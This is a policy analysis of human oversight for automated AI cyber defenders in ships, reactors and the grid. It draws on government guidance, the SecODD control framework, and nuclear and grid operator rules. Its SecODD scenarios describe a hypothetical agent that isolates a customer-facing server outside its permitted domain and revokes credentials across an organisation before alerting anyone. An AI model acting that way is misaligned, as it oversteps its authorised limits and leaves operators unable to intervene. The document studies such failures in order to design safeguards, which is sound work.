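In *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents in which the automation needed their consent. In each descent, either the air traffic controller's instruction had incompatible goals or the automation was about to carry it out inappropriately. The pilots often missed these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so failed to stop the action. When the automation was about to carry out an instruction inappropriately, pilots were most likely to miss the mistake if the automation did more than they expected.

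An engineer who approves isolating a cooling controller could easily make the same mistake, expecting to lose the display but not the standby pump.

In *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002), twelve people each controlled up to four simulated drones, either by hand, with software that waited for their consent, or with software that acted unless they objected. Performance was clearly better with the software that waited for consent than with either alternative. The group was small, but the result supports the suspicion that people contribute less when software can act without their reply.

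Pilots train constantly on the systems they supervise, while a ship's engineer might see a containment request once a year, so she may well do worse than a pilot. But she could also do better, because she usually has minutes to decide and can go and look at the equipment. Trials with engineers, a simulated plant and realistic false alarms would give better evidence about this than either aviation study. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues write in *The Cyber Defense Review* that the problems of trust and explainability in teams of people and AI are well documented.

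### The Five Eyes guidance of May 2026

On 1 May 2026 six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) issued joint advice on AI agents, mainly those built on language models. The advice, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), recommends using such agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, that recommendation rules out nearly every containment action on a running engine.

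The agencies advise owners to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to choose safeguards to match. Agents should not carry out high-impact actions without prior human approval. The agencies' examples of actions that need a human checkpoint include resetting systems and deleting critical records. A person should also review any request to delete logs. For high-stakes actions, the agencies recommend agreement among several agents as well as human approval.

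They recommend that designers or operators, never the agent itself, decide when an action needs approval. An agent that may skip approval whenever it is confident will also skip it when it is confident but wrong.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also recommend that an agent stop and refer the matter to a person when it is uncertain. Stopping is harmless for an agent that orders spare parts, but a defender that stops halfway through isolating a zone may leave one of two redundant controllers disconnected and the intruder still inside. Its designers would have to define what stopping means at each step, much as they define a safe state for a machine. The agencies wrote for IT environments and refer readers to separate principles for governance in OT, which may explain why their guidance leaves this gap.

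### The August guidance on AI in cyber defence

A second document, NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026), deals specifically with defenders. It describes how AI can help to detect attacks, respond to them and recover, and calls human oversight essential. The New Zealand agency published it on 12 August with partners in Australia, Britain and Canada. No US agency co-authored it.

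*Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, Australian edition, May 2026) recommends human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions". It advises keeping autonomous actions narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible.

These two recommendations seem to conflict for some actions. Disabling a laptop's network port changes the state of the network, so the first seems to require approval. But the action is also narrow and reversible, so the second seems to allow the agent to do it alone. The agencies probably mean that humans can approve small actions in advance but should decide on large ones at the time.

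Within an incident, the same text similarly allows AI to run several response playbooks in parallel at machine speed while people keep control of high-impact decisions. In uncertain cases, AI should propose containment for a person to review. It may also start automated recovery, but a person must approve destructive or irreversible changes, such as system restoration and data rollback. That requirement would cover reloading a ship's cooling controller. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also warns against poorly governed connections that let AI directly start actions in operational or high-availability environments.

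The Australian text lists oversight fatigue and overreliance among the risks, and suggests asking suppliers how they keep analysts from trusting the AI blindly. Neither it nor the Five Eyes advice cites a trial of how well people decide whether to approve containment actions. Both support human approval by reasoning about consequences, an argument that is strong for rare, drastic actions and weaker when someone must review dozens of requests in a night.

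### NCSC's framework for rating risk

NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026), by Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, addresses where to start. It opens with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. Defenders need a method that works, as attackers do, but they also need the agreement of everyone whose systems the action might break.

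According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Chismon accepts that AI attacks will grow and that automated defence may struggle to keep up. He proposes a framework for estimating how risky each defensive action is, so that owners can automate the least risky ones first. These often consist of advising a person, without changing the system.

Chismon also wants research into proving deterministically that a "low-risk" action really is low-risk, because a probable answer isn't good enough. AI might analyse traffic logs to show conclusively that an organisation knows every route by which clients connect, or reverse-engineer a program to identify every network call it could make.

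On the example ship, these two methods could give different answers. A month of traffic logs might contain no order to the standby pump because the main pump never weakened, and an owner who relied on the logs would conclude that disconnecting the cooling controller is harmless. Examining the controller's program would reveal that it can send the order. The second method is therefore much more convincing for rare but vital messages, though it wouldn't show whether the pump has another way to start.

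With this approach, owners do the work before an attack. An owner who has proved that an action is harmless can pre-authorise it without worrying much about *p*, because false containment then does almost no harm. ITPro also quotes Chismon's warning that organisations can't simply wait for agentic defence and must keep improving their security by traditional means.

### SecODD: permission as a set of combinations

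The government documents describe the qualities of a good permission but not how to write one down or check it. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) proposes a method for both. It borrows the idea of an operational design domain from self-driving cars, where the term means the conditions in which a car may drive itself, such as a motorway in dry weather.

For a cyber defender, the domain is a set of permitted combinations of four things: the asset, the time, the sensitivity of the data and the response. In their notation,

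ODD ⊆ A × T × D × P,

where A contains the types of asset, T the time windows, D the levels of data sensitivity and P the responses. Permission attaches to the whole combination. An agent might be free to isolate an office laptop during normal operation but not during a software migration.

In a worked example for a company's security operations centre, the agent may observe, raise alerts, slow traffic and isolate single computers, but not revoke login credentials across the whole organisation. Actions affecting customer-facing services need approval from two people, and if information about planned changes is missing or out of date, the agent may only advise. Another rule can temporarily widen what the agent may do. For instance, strong signs of ransomware together with a recent integrity check might allow it to isolate a production system that is normally off limits. This exception is useful,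 but an attacker who can fake the signs can also exploit it.

At any moment the agent is in one of four control states:

| State | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| s₀, advisory | Propose an action for a person to ratify |
| s₁, reversible | Act alone if it can undo the action within a set time |
| s₂, high-impact | Carry out pre-authorised drastic actions, with mandatory review afterwards |
| s₃, halt | Nothing beyond a minimal set of functions |

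Alarms, human overrides and failed software updates can move the agent between states. A qualified operator must be able to halt it through at least two independent channels.

### Measuring whether anyone could intervene

The most useful part of SecODD is a number for human oversight. Kang and colleagues define

P_int(s, t) = the probability of a qualified override within the time limit, given state *s* and time *t*.

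An owner estimates P_int from records of how fast people acknowledged alarms, whether the override channels worked and who was on call. If engineers on a ship stopped a simulated containment within five minutes in 38 of 40 daytime drills and 18 of 40 night drills, P_int would be 0.95 by day and 0.45 by night. The average of 0.7 would be too low for the day and too high for the night.

Three tiers determine what the owner must do. Tier 1 covers agents that only advise, which need ordinary AI governance. Tier 2 covers reversible actions and requires a risk assessment, logging, and working means of override, rollback and safety updates. Tier 3 covers high-impact actions and adds formal authorisation, independent validation, financial responsibility and incident reporting. It also requires all seven conditions of what Kang and colleagues call the Mitigation Safe Harbor:

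1. The owner keeps a versioned statement of the permitted combinations and a list of forbidden actions.
2. People authorise high-impact actions in advance and can review them within the time limit.
3. Independent testers attack the agent and also run it in "shadow mode", where it takes no real action.
4. Logs record the inputs, software versions, commands and overrides, and reveal any tampering.
5. The owner installs safety-critical updates by the supplier's deadline.
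6. Several override channels work, and staff rehearse overrides and rollbacks on a published schedule.
7. The owner reports incidents to the competent registry at 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

Despite its name, the safe harbour gives nobody legal immunity. It organises the evidence that an owner took due care.

After an incident, a score combines the main questions:

L = α × [action outside the domain] + β × (1 − P_int) + γ × [safe-harbour condition violated].

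Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not, and policymakers choose the weights α, β and γ. If all three weights were 1, a forbidden action on the night shift above would score 1 + 0.55 = 1.55, even if the owner met every safe-harbour condition. A higher score indicates greater accountability for the organisation that deployed the agent, but the formula does not calculate damages.

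### A false ransomware alarm

Kang and colleagues apply the framework to an agent that mistakes an approved bulk migration by staff for a ransomware attack. The migration renames a large number of files on a critical application server, as ransomware typically does. The agent isolates the server from the network, ends its sessions and freezes the account its software uses. The isolation interrupts a service that customers depend on.

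Reviewers first establish the control state, which Kang and colleagues give as s₁, reversible action. They then find that the action was outside the domain, because nobody had entered the migration window in the agent's permissions. The other three checks succeed: the logs are complete enough, a person could have overridden the agent in time, and the rollback works. Most of the responsibility falls on the organisation that deployed the agent, because it failed to connect the agent to the calendar of planned changes. The supplier is partly responsible for not testing how the detector reacts to unusual but legitimate activity, and the infrastructure provider is partly responsible for its delivery of the logs.

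Kang and colleagues recommend that the agent should be limited to giving advice when it lacks information about planned changes, should need two independent signs of ransomware before it isolates anything, and should lose its authority after repeated false alarms on the same kind of critical asset. Requiring two signs matches the earlier calculation, provided the signs are independent. A bulk migration may rename files and cause heavy disk activity, so separate detectors for these signs would raise two false alarms from the same cause.

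The review was more lenient than the framework's own definitions allow. Those definitions list freezing a software account on a critical workload as a high-impact action (state s₂), and the framework's worked example requires two people to approve isolating a customer-facing service. By those standards, the agent acted in the wrong tier and without the required approval, so the check on human involvement should have failed too. If the framework's designers can put an action in the wrong tier, busy operators will as well, and the tier determines which safeguards apply.

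In the second scenario, a clock drifts during maintenance and makes legitimate one-time passwords fail. An agent mistakes the failures for an attack and revokes credentials across the whole organisation. Here the check on human involvement does fail, because the agent alerts a person only after it has acted.

Both outcomes are illustrations that Kang and colleagues reasoned through from assumed facts, not measurements from a working operations centre. They say the thresholds, such as having 95% of the required evidence, need calibration for each sector. The setting is an office network. On a ship, the domain's dimensions would need to include the state of the machinery and the phase of the voyage, probably in place of data sensitivity.

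### Speed against approval

The most prominent advocate of speed is Anne Keast-Butler, director of GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that includes NCSC. SecurityWeek quotes her lecture at Bletchley Park on 27 May 2026, in which she said that GCHQ had a blueprint for building agentic AI into "machine speed cyber defense". The resulting project, Cyber Shield, would first find weaknesses and later also contain breaches. ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* reports that NCSC wants agents reliable enough for system owners to authorise them to make significant changes in real time.

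This is a case for pre-authorisation, since the owners keep control and decide in advance what the agents may do. But it describes a goal rather than what existing agents can do, and NCSC lists reliable, explainable AI among the things the project still needs.

Rik Ferguson of Forescout, a security vendor, agrees that defence at human speed will struggle against automated attackers. But in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, he warns that the wrong defensive action in critical environments, especially in OT, can be as disruptive as the attack. He sees the best opportunities in visibility, triage and early intervention. His caution is somewhat more credible because his employer would presumably gain from a stronger endorsement.

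MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) disputes that AI has made attacks newly fast. WannaCry, the ransomware worm of 2017, spread between computers and networks by itself and reached an estimated 3 to 16 million machines. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw two months earlier, so a defender who had installed it didn't need to react in seconds. But WannaCry relied on one flaw and couldn't change its approach, whereas Booz Allen's AI attackers often found another route when a control blocked them. Patching and segmentation still give defenders time against such attackers, but less than against a worm like WannaCry.

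The main reason to require human approval is that the agent lacks relevant information. Someone nearby could have told it about the migration in SecODD's example, the technician with the laptop or the ship's position in the channel. Connecting the agent to the maintenance calendar and the ship's bridge would also provide some of these facts, so the argument for approval weakens as those connections improve. Some of the argument remains, because people forget to update calendars and an intruder can falsify them.

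The two sides conflict most when nobody is available to approve an action. At night, with the engine room unattended, approval might take 20 minutes. In the waiting calculation, a longer delay raises *h* and favors acting at once. In SecODD, the same absence lowers P_int and counts against letting the agent act. Both concerns are valid, because a slow answer makes an attack more damaging and also means that nobody will correct the agent's mistake.

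Which consideration should take priority depends on the action. Blocking a laptop's port at 3 a.m. does little harm if the agent is wrong, so the owner can pre-authorise it and let the engineer review it in the morning. Stopping the engine could put the ship in danger before the engineer reaches the controls. If the owner thinks a cyber attack might require a decision about stopping the engine at night, it is better to keep an engineer on watch.

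## Certificates, licences and change control written for people and fixed software

An automated defender that stays within every limit on isolating, stopping and restoring equipment may still need approval from a classification society or a regulator. Many of their rules assume that software behaves the same way every time, that a qualified person gives the orders, and that security software is separate from a plant's safety equipment. None of these assumptions fully holds for a learned agent that can isolate or stop machinery.

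### Tests with an expected result

Section 5 of E26 covers how to show that a ship complies. Before delivery, the shipyard writes a test procedure, the classification society approves it, and a surveyor watches the yard carry it out on board. IACS requires the procedure to include the test equipment, starting conditions, detailed steps, expected result and pass criteria. The description of the set-up must let somebody repeat the test and expect the same result. After delivery, the owner must keep the procedure up to date as the ship and the threats to it change.

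A network switch that blocks unknown devices fits this scheme well, because the yard can test it with an unknown laptop and it will behave the same way next year. A learned agent fits less easily, but not because its neural network is unreadable. IACS's *Computer-based systems* (2023), usually cited as UR E22, sets the general rules for software on ships and has suppliers verify their software by "black-box" methods, in which testers vary the inputs and observe the outputs without needing to know how the program works inside.

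Repeatability is harder to achieve, but the designer of a reinforcement learning agent can largely ensure it by freezing the policy and always taking the highest-scoring action instead of choosing at random. A language model that runs on a supplier's servers may answer the same question differently on different days, because the servers process requests in varying groups, which can cause tiny rounding differences that change a word. An owner can avoid most of this variation by running a fixed copy of the model on fixed hardware.

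The expected result of a test could be that the propulsion controls stay connected and the bridge receives an alarm, which would leave the agent free to choose how it stops the intruder. E26 doesn't rule this out. But a surveyor can watch only a few dozen attacks, and an agent that handles all of them safely may still mishandle the next one.

Under E22, how closely a classification society checks a system depends on what could happen if the system failed. Failure of a category I system, such as a diagnostic tool or the cabin entertainment, cannot cause danger, and societies normally don't check these systems. Failure of a category II system, such as fuel treatment, could eventually cause danger. Failure of a category III system could cause danger immediately. IACS's examples of category III systems include propulsion control, steering control and electric power.

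A defender that only writes alerts resembles the diagnostic tool in category I. If the same defender can isolate the propulsion controls, doing so by mistake in a narrow channel could immediately endanger the ship, which points to category III. IACS doesn't list cyber defenders among its examples, but it requires a decision on the category of each system on each ship. An owner could therefore move a defender from category I to category III by granting it one more permission, without changing its code.

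### When a change makes a new system

E26 requires changes to a ship's computer-based systems to go through management of change, the formal review set out in E22. IACS's examples are new versions of acquired software, new hardware, modified control logic and changes to configurable parameters. These were presumably not written with learned agents in mind, but they cover most of the changes made to such an agent.

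| Change to the defender | Closest example in E22 | Is it a modification? |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody retrains the policy | Modified control logic | Yes |
| The supplier replaces the language model | New version of acquired software | Yes |
| Somebody rewrites the prompt (the standing instructions to a language model) | Changed parameter | Yes |
| The owner adds a permitted action | Modified control logic or changed parameter | Yes, and the category may change too |
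| An engineer enters a job in the maintenance calendar that the agent reads | None | Probably not, if the tests included such entries |
| The agent stores a memory of an incident | None | Unclear; it should count if the agent then answers the same alert differently |
| The agent updates its policy on board | Modified control logic | Yes, every time |

The review starts with an impact analysis, which determines how critical the change is, what tests it needs and who must approve it. The supplier tests the new version before anyone installs it on board. After installation, someone verifies on board that the change works and runs a regression test to check that nothing else has got worse. It must also be possible to return to the previous version. The society usually inspects the records at the annual survey, but some changes need its approval beforehand. Suppliers must also explain their own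 process, and ABS's *IACS UR E27 Cybersecurity Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* lists a management of change plan among the documents they submit for approval.

A retrained agent differs most from ordinary software in regression testing. An engineer who corrects the wording of an alarm can argue convincingly that the pump logic hasn't changed. Retraining can change any of the agent's responses, including those to attacks that the new training didn't involve, so the supplier would have to repeat every test. The same is true of a new language model and, to a lesser extent, a new prompt.

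Returning to the old version is easy by comparison, because the owner can keep the old policy as a file. If the prompt, the action mask or the safety shield's catalogue changed at the same time, the owner must restore those too. But IACS also requires an analysis of every roll-back to find and eliminate the root cause. If a retrained agent starts isolating the wrong controller, its developers may never find out which part of the training caused it.

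A frozen policy can pass this review, at some expense, but an agent that keeps learning on board almost certainly can't. If it updated itself once an hour, it would produce 8,760 versions between annual surveys, and E22 requires each version to have a unique identity, an impact analysis before the change and a record after it. The agent could instead collect data on board while its developers retrain it ashore, perhaps twice a year, and send each new version through the review. It would then learn more slowly, but an investigator could establish exactly which policy was running when an accident happened.

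A frozen policy can still become wrong, because rewiring a standby pump can make a previously harmless isolation dangerous. Changes to the machinery should therefore prompt new tests of the defender.

E22 allows some lighter treatment, because the impact analysis determines how far the other steps apply and only the change record is always compulsory. A society could accept a short procedure for adding one sentence to a prompt. That would be risky with present language models, since a small change of wording can alter their behaviour unpredictably.

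### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, its software for detecting and stopping cyberattacks. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment. There was no attack, and no agent had decided to contain anything, but an automated defender in a plant would need deep access to the computers it protects, as Falcon does. Part of Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, where one error can crash the whole machine.

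CrowdStrike published its analysis of the cause that August. The update contained no new program code, only "content", data specifying what behaviour Falcon should look for. The content referred to 21 input values, but the program supplied 20. Earlier content had accepted anything in the twenty-first position, so the program had never tried to read it and the tests had passed. The new content required a specific value there, so the program tried to read past the end of its list and crashed. A separate checking tool had approved the content because it was also designed for 21 values.

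Customers could stay one or two versions behind on Falcon's program, and many did as a precaution. That option didn't apply to content updates, which went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't run long enough to download the correction. Staff had to start them one by one in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand.

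The content would probably have counted as a changed parameter under E22 and needed a review. CrowdStrike had treated it less strictly than software, and a supplier could easily do the same with a prompt or a retrained policy. But a full review would delay updates that describe new attacks, and a ship that receives them three weeks late is exposed for those three weeks.

CrowdStrike has since begun releasing content in stages and letting customers decide when to accept it. A shipping company could similarly update one ship in port first, then a few more, and never update both units of a redundant pair on the same day. It also needs a way to restore the old version when the updated computer won't start, such as a spare copy that a crew member can load without a network.

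### How much testing would be enough

The principles for AI in OT that CISA and its partners issued in December 2025 are the most relevant official advice on testing. The agencies recommend that operators test AI away from the live plant before using it there, and keep checking its performance afterwards. They say people should remain responsible for decisions that affect safety, and are particularly sceptical of letting language models make them. They also say operators should know how to run the plant without the AI, so that they can notice when it is wrong.

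For failsafes, the agencies want AI that can fail without stopping the process, a way for operators to bypass it or switch it off, and procedures for its failure in the plant's existing safety and incident plans. For a ship's defender, this would mean that the engineer can disconnect it at any time and that someone knows how to lift any isolation it leaves in force. The principles are voluntary and set no pass mark, so a surveyor could use them to decide what to ask a supplier for but not to judge whether the answers are good enough.

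The UK's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme came closer to a usable method, though it did not turn its evaluations into a certification standard. QinetiQ's mission-based scoring and BAE Systems' trained attackers together suggest a sequence in which an agent passes a simulation that is cheap to run, then one with trained attackers, then a test on physical equipment. A trial in shadow mode, which SecODD requires for high-impact actions, could follow on the ship itself.

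Nor do these methods settle how many tests an agent needs. If an agent takes a dangerous action in a fraction *p* of attacks, the chance that *n* independent tests reveal no such action is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, the tester needs enough flawless runs to bring this chance down to 5%:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3/*p*.

Testing an agent against a limit of one dangerous action in 100 attacks requires 299 flawless runs, and a limit of one in 1,000 requires 2,995. If one run goes wrong, the second figure rises to about 4,740. A simulator can complete these runs overnight. On a physical test rig, at an hour per run, 2,995 runs would take about four months without a break, and a retrained agent would have to start again.

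Even then, the result covers only attacks that resemble the tests and occur in the same proportions, and a real attacker has no reason to keep to either. BAE's kind of test is therefore better used to find weaknesses, with a separately tested safety shield to prevent the worst actions.

### Licensed operators at a nuclear plant

Rules that reserve an action for a qualified person are strictest in nuclear power. One condition of US reactor licences, section 50.54(i) of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, forbids a plant's owner to let anyone other than a licensed operator or senior operator manipulate the reactor's controls, with a narrow exemption elsewhere in the rules. The eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of the code, defines "controls" as apparatus and mechanisms whose manipulation directly affects the reactor's reactivity (the state of its chain reaction)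 or power level. Control rods are an example.

Paragraph (j) covers other equipment whose operation may affect reactivity or power, such as a pump that feeds water to the steam generators. An unlicensed person may operate it only with the "knowledge and consent" of a licensed operator present at the controls. Paragraph (k) requires a licensed operator to be at the controls whenever the reactor is running.

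Most network isolations fall under neither paragraph. Cutting a supplier's connection to an office computer or isolating a server that only stores old readings doesn't affect the reactor. If an isolation could slow a feedwater pump or trip the turbine, paragraph (j) is the natural rule to apply, because operating the network equipment may then affect power. The shutdown at Hatch shows how hard this is to judge beforehand. Nobody would have classed a computer on the business network as such equipment, yet restarting it shut the reactor down.

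It is debatable whether these paragraphs bind software, but the safer reading treats a program's action as the owner's. Paragraph (i) forbids manipulation by "anyone" without a licence, and a program is not a person, so a plant owner could conclude that the rule doesn't cover automation. Reactors already have systems that shut them down automatically, but those are part of the design that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed before it licensed the plant. A defender installed later is not part of that design, and it would be odd if an owner could avoid the operator rule by having a program do what an unlicensed person may not.

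Consent is also hard to give in advance. Paragraph (j) does not expressly require separate consent for each action, so an operator might agree at the start of a shift that the defender may isolate a certain pump controller. But the rule requires both knowledge and consent from somebody at the controls. An approval that an engineering manager signed last year would not meet it. Nor would an alarm after the isolation, because the operator would not have known of the isolation when it happened.

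The rules for recovery are even stricter. A senior operator must be present at the plant during recovery from an unplanned shutdown, so an automated defender that caused one could not restart the reactor by itself.

An automated defender might also be installed with little scrutiny under the NRC's rules for changing a cyber security plan. Owners need prior approval for changes that make the plan less effective, but they may make other changes first and report them within two months. An owner would naturally argue that an automated defender improves security. The separate rules on modifying the plant would still apply, so the same system could look harmless in one review and risky in another.

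### What changes for advanced reactors

New US rules for advanced reactors, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026). Section 50.54 still applies to existing plants. Part 53 allows "self-reliant-mitigation" plants, which don't depend on people to limit the consequences of an accident, to use "generally licensed" operators. The plant trains and examines these operators itself under a programme that the NRC approves.

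eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* shows that the rule on controls is almost the same as before, except that it also admits generally licensed operators. The rule on other equipment is noticeably looser. Somebody may operate it whenever a licensed operator is monitoring the plant's conditions, and the text no longer mentions knowledge or consent. A defender that isolates a pump controller while an operator watches the plant would therefore probably satisfy Part 53, even if the operator hadn't agreed to it.

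| Action by the defender | Existing plants (Part 50) | Advanced plants (Part 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate an office computer | Operator rules don't apply | Operator rules don't apply |
| Isolate a controller whose loss may change reactor power | With the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls | While a licensed operator is monitoring the plant |
| Move the control rods on its own suspicion | Reserved for licensed operators | Reserved for licensed operators |
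| Depart from a licence condition to stop an attack | Not part of the paragraphs above | Only in an emergency, after a licensed operator approves |

The entries are interpretations of rules that do not mention automated defenders. They exclude automatic protection that the NRC has reviewed as part of the plant's design.

Part 53 also contains a precedent for software that refuses an order. The rule allows plants to adjust their output to follow demand on the grid if an operator, an automatic protection system or an automated control system can immediately refuse a demand that could challenge safe operation. A defender that rejects a malicious command to raise power would do something similar. The permission applies only to following demand, though, and refusing a change is usually safer than making one.

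An applicant could include a defender in the plant's design from the start. eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires applicants to explain which safety functions they assign to people, automation or the plant's physical characteristics. The NRC could then examine the defender's role before the plant operates.

The same section requires that licensed operators be able to start a shutdown immediately from wherever they are. If their control room is some distance from the plant, isolating the plant from outside networks could prevent this just as an attack begins. The isolation would then break the rule unless the designer gave the shutdown order its own path that the defender can't cut.

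Microreactors may get looser rules. The NRC has proposed a Part 57 for them, and National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026) reports that the agency asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation. The final rule is due by 23 November 2026, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). It seems not to be final yet, since ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* describes a different rule as the first major reactor change completed under the executive order that set the deadline.

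The rules for existing plants may also change. In July, NRC (2026) proposed a broad revision of reactor licensing and safety oversight. NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) had already announced work on Part 55, which contains the definition of "controls". For now, recent changes relax the conditions for a defender at an advanced reactor but do not give it an operator's powers.

### Certified operators on the grid

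Rules for the high-voltage grid in North America also reserve jobs for qualified people, but they do so by regulating who may fill operating positions. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards for the grid. Its standard PER-003-2 requires the organisations that coordinate, balance and operate the transmission system to staff their real-time operating positions with NERC-certified operators. These operators must show competence in areas such as emergency operations, voltage control and protection. Somebody without a certificate may carry out these tasks only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position, who remains responsible.

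PER-003 doesn't list actions that only a certified operator may take. Opening a circuit breaker to relieve an overloaded line is clearly part of the operator's job, but isolating a substation's network is not, as long as the substation keeps working and operators can still monitor it from the control room. If the isolation removes readings that an operator needs to balance the system, it interferes with a task she is responsible for, even though neither she nor the defender has touched a breaker. The standard also doesn't cover operators inside a power station, so it doesn't apply to a defender that stops one turbine.

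The standard doesn't prohibit automatic action either. Protective relays open breakers in a fraction of a second, and "remedial action schemes" automatically disconnect generators or customers when a particular line fails. Another NERC standard, PRC-012-2, requires the regional reliability coordinator to review such a scheme before it enters service and again before a functional change. This review is probably the best model for overseeing a defender that can affect the grid. But while engineers can state exactly which event will trigger a remedial action scheme and what it will disconnect, the supplier of a learned agent usually can't do the same unless the agent chooses only among a few prepared actions.

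### Security software under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. In critical infrastructure, these are AI systems that providers intend as safety components in managing and operating road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The list covers waterworks and power stations but not merchant ships, oil pipelines or ordinary factories, although their equipment may fall under the Act's separate rules for regulated products.

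The Act as adopted in 2024 defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify. It lists systems that monitor water pressure as an example of components that should qualify.

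The exclusion works as intended for a defender that detects intruders and blocks their connections. If the defender fails, the plant loses some protection against attackers but runs as before. Without the exclusion, a waterworks might need legal advice to show that even a spam filter isn't high-risk.

A defender that can stop a turbine is harder to classify. One argument for excluding it is that the provider's intended purpose matters under the Act, and the provider can truthfully say that the defender stops the turbine only to defeat an attack. The recital also contains no exception for powerful security tools. Even a firewall can do physical harm if it blocks the wrong message, so a test based only on whether a malfunction could hurt someone would leave very little of the exclusion.

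However, a recital helps to interpret a law but cannot override its articles, and this defender closely fits the second half of the definition, because a false containment that stops the turbine is a malfunction that can endanger people and property. The word "solely" also matters, because a provider that advertises its agent as bringing the turbine to a safe state during an attack has described a safety function, whatever the cause of the danger.

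The second argument is stronger where the agent can command the equipment directly, because an agent that decides when a turbine stops no longer serves only to protect computers. The exclusion more plausibly covers an agent that can only ask a separate, conventional safety system to act, and most plausibly covers one limited to network connections. A provider with a product near the boundary would be wise to prepare for the high-risk duties, because a regulator will probably first examine the question after an accident.

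Those duties include risk management, automatic logs, and human oversight with a way to halt the system in a safe state. The provider of a high-risk system for critical infrastructure assesses its own compliance, without needing outside inspectors. It could therefore have to produce more documents than a ship's supplier, with less independent checking than a surveyor provides.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. Those for critical infrastructure were due in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and moved that date to 2 December 2027 and the date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

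The Act accommodates agents that keep learning better than E22 does. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider defined in advance and covered in the first assessment don't count as substantial. A provider could, for example, specify that an agent may adjust its alarm thresholds within fixed limits. It would be much harder to define in advance everything that retraining a whole policy might change.

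Retraining also affects when the Act begins to apply. Under its transitional rule, a high-risk system on the market before the duties start is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, with a separate deadline for systems that public authorities use. A waterworks company that buys a defender in 2027 could run it for years outside the high-risk rules, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. This gives the company a reason to keep an old policy in place while attackers improve, and the supplier a reason to describe each retraining as minor.
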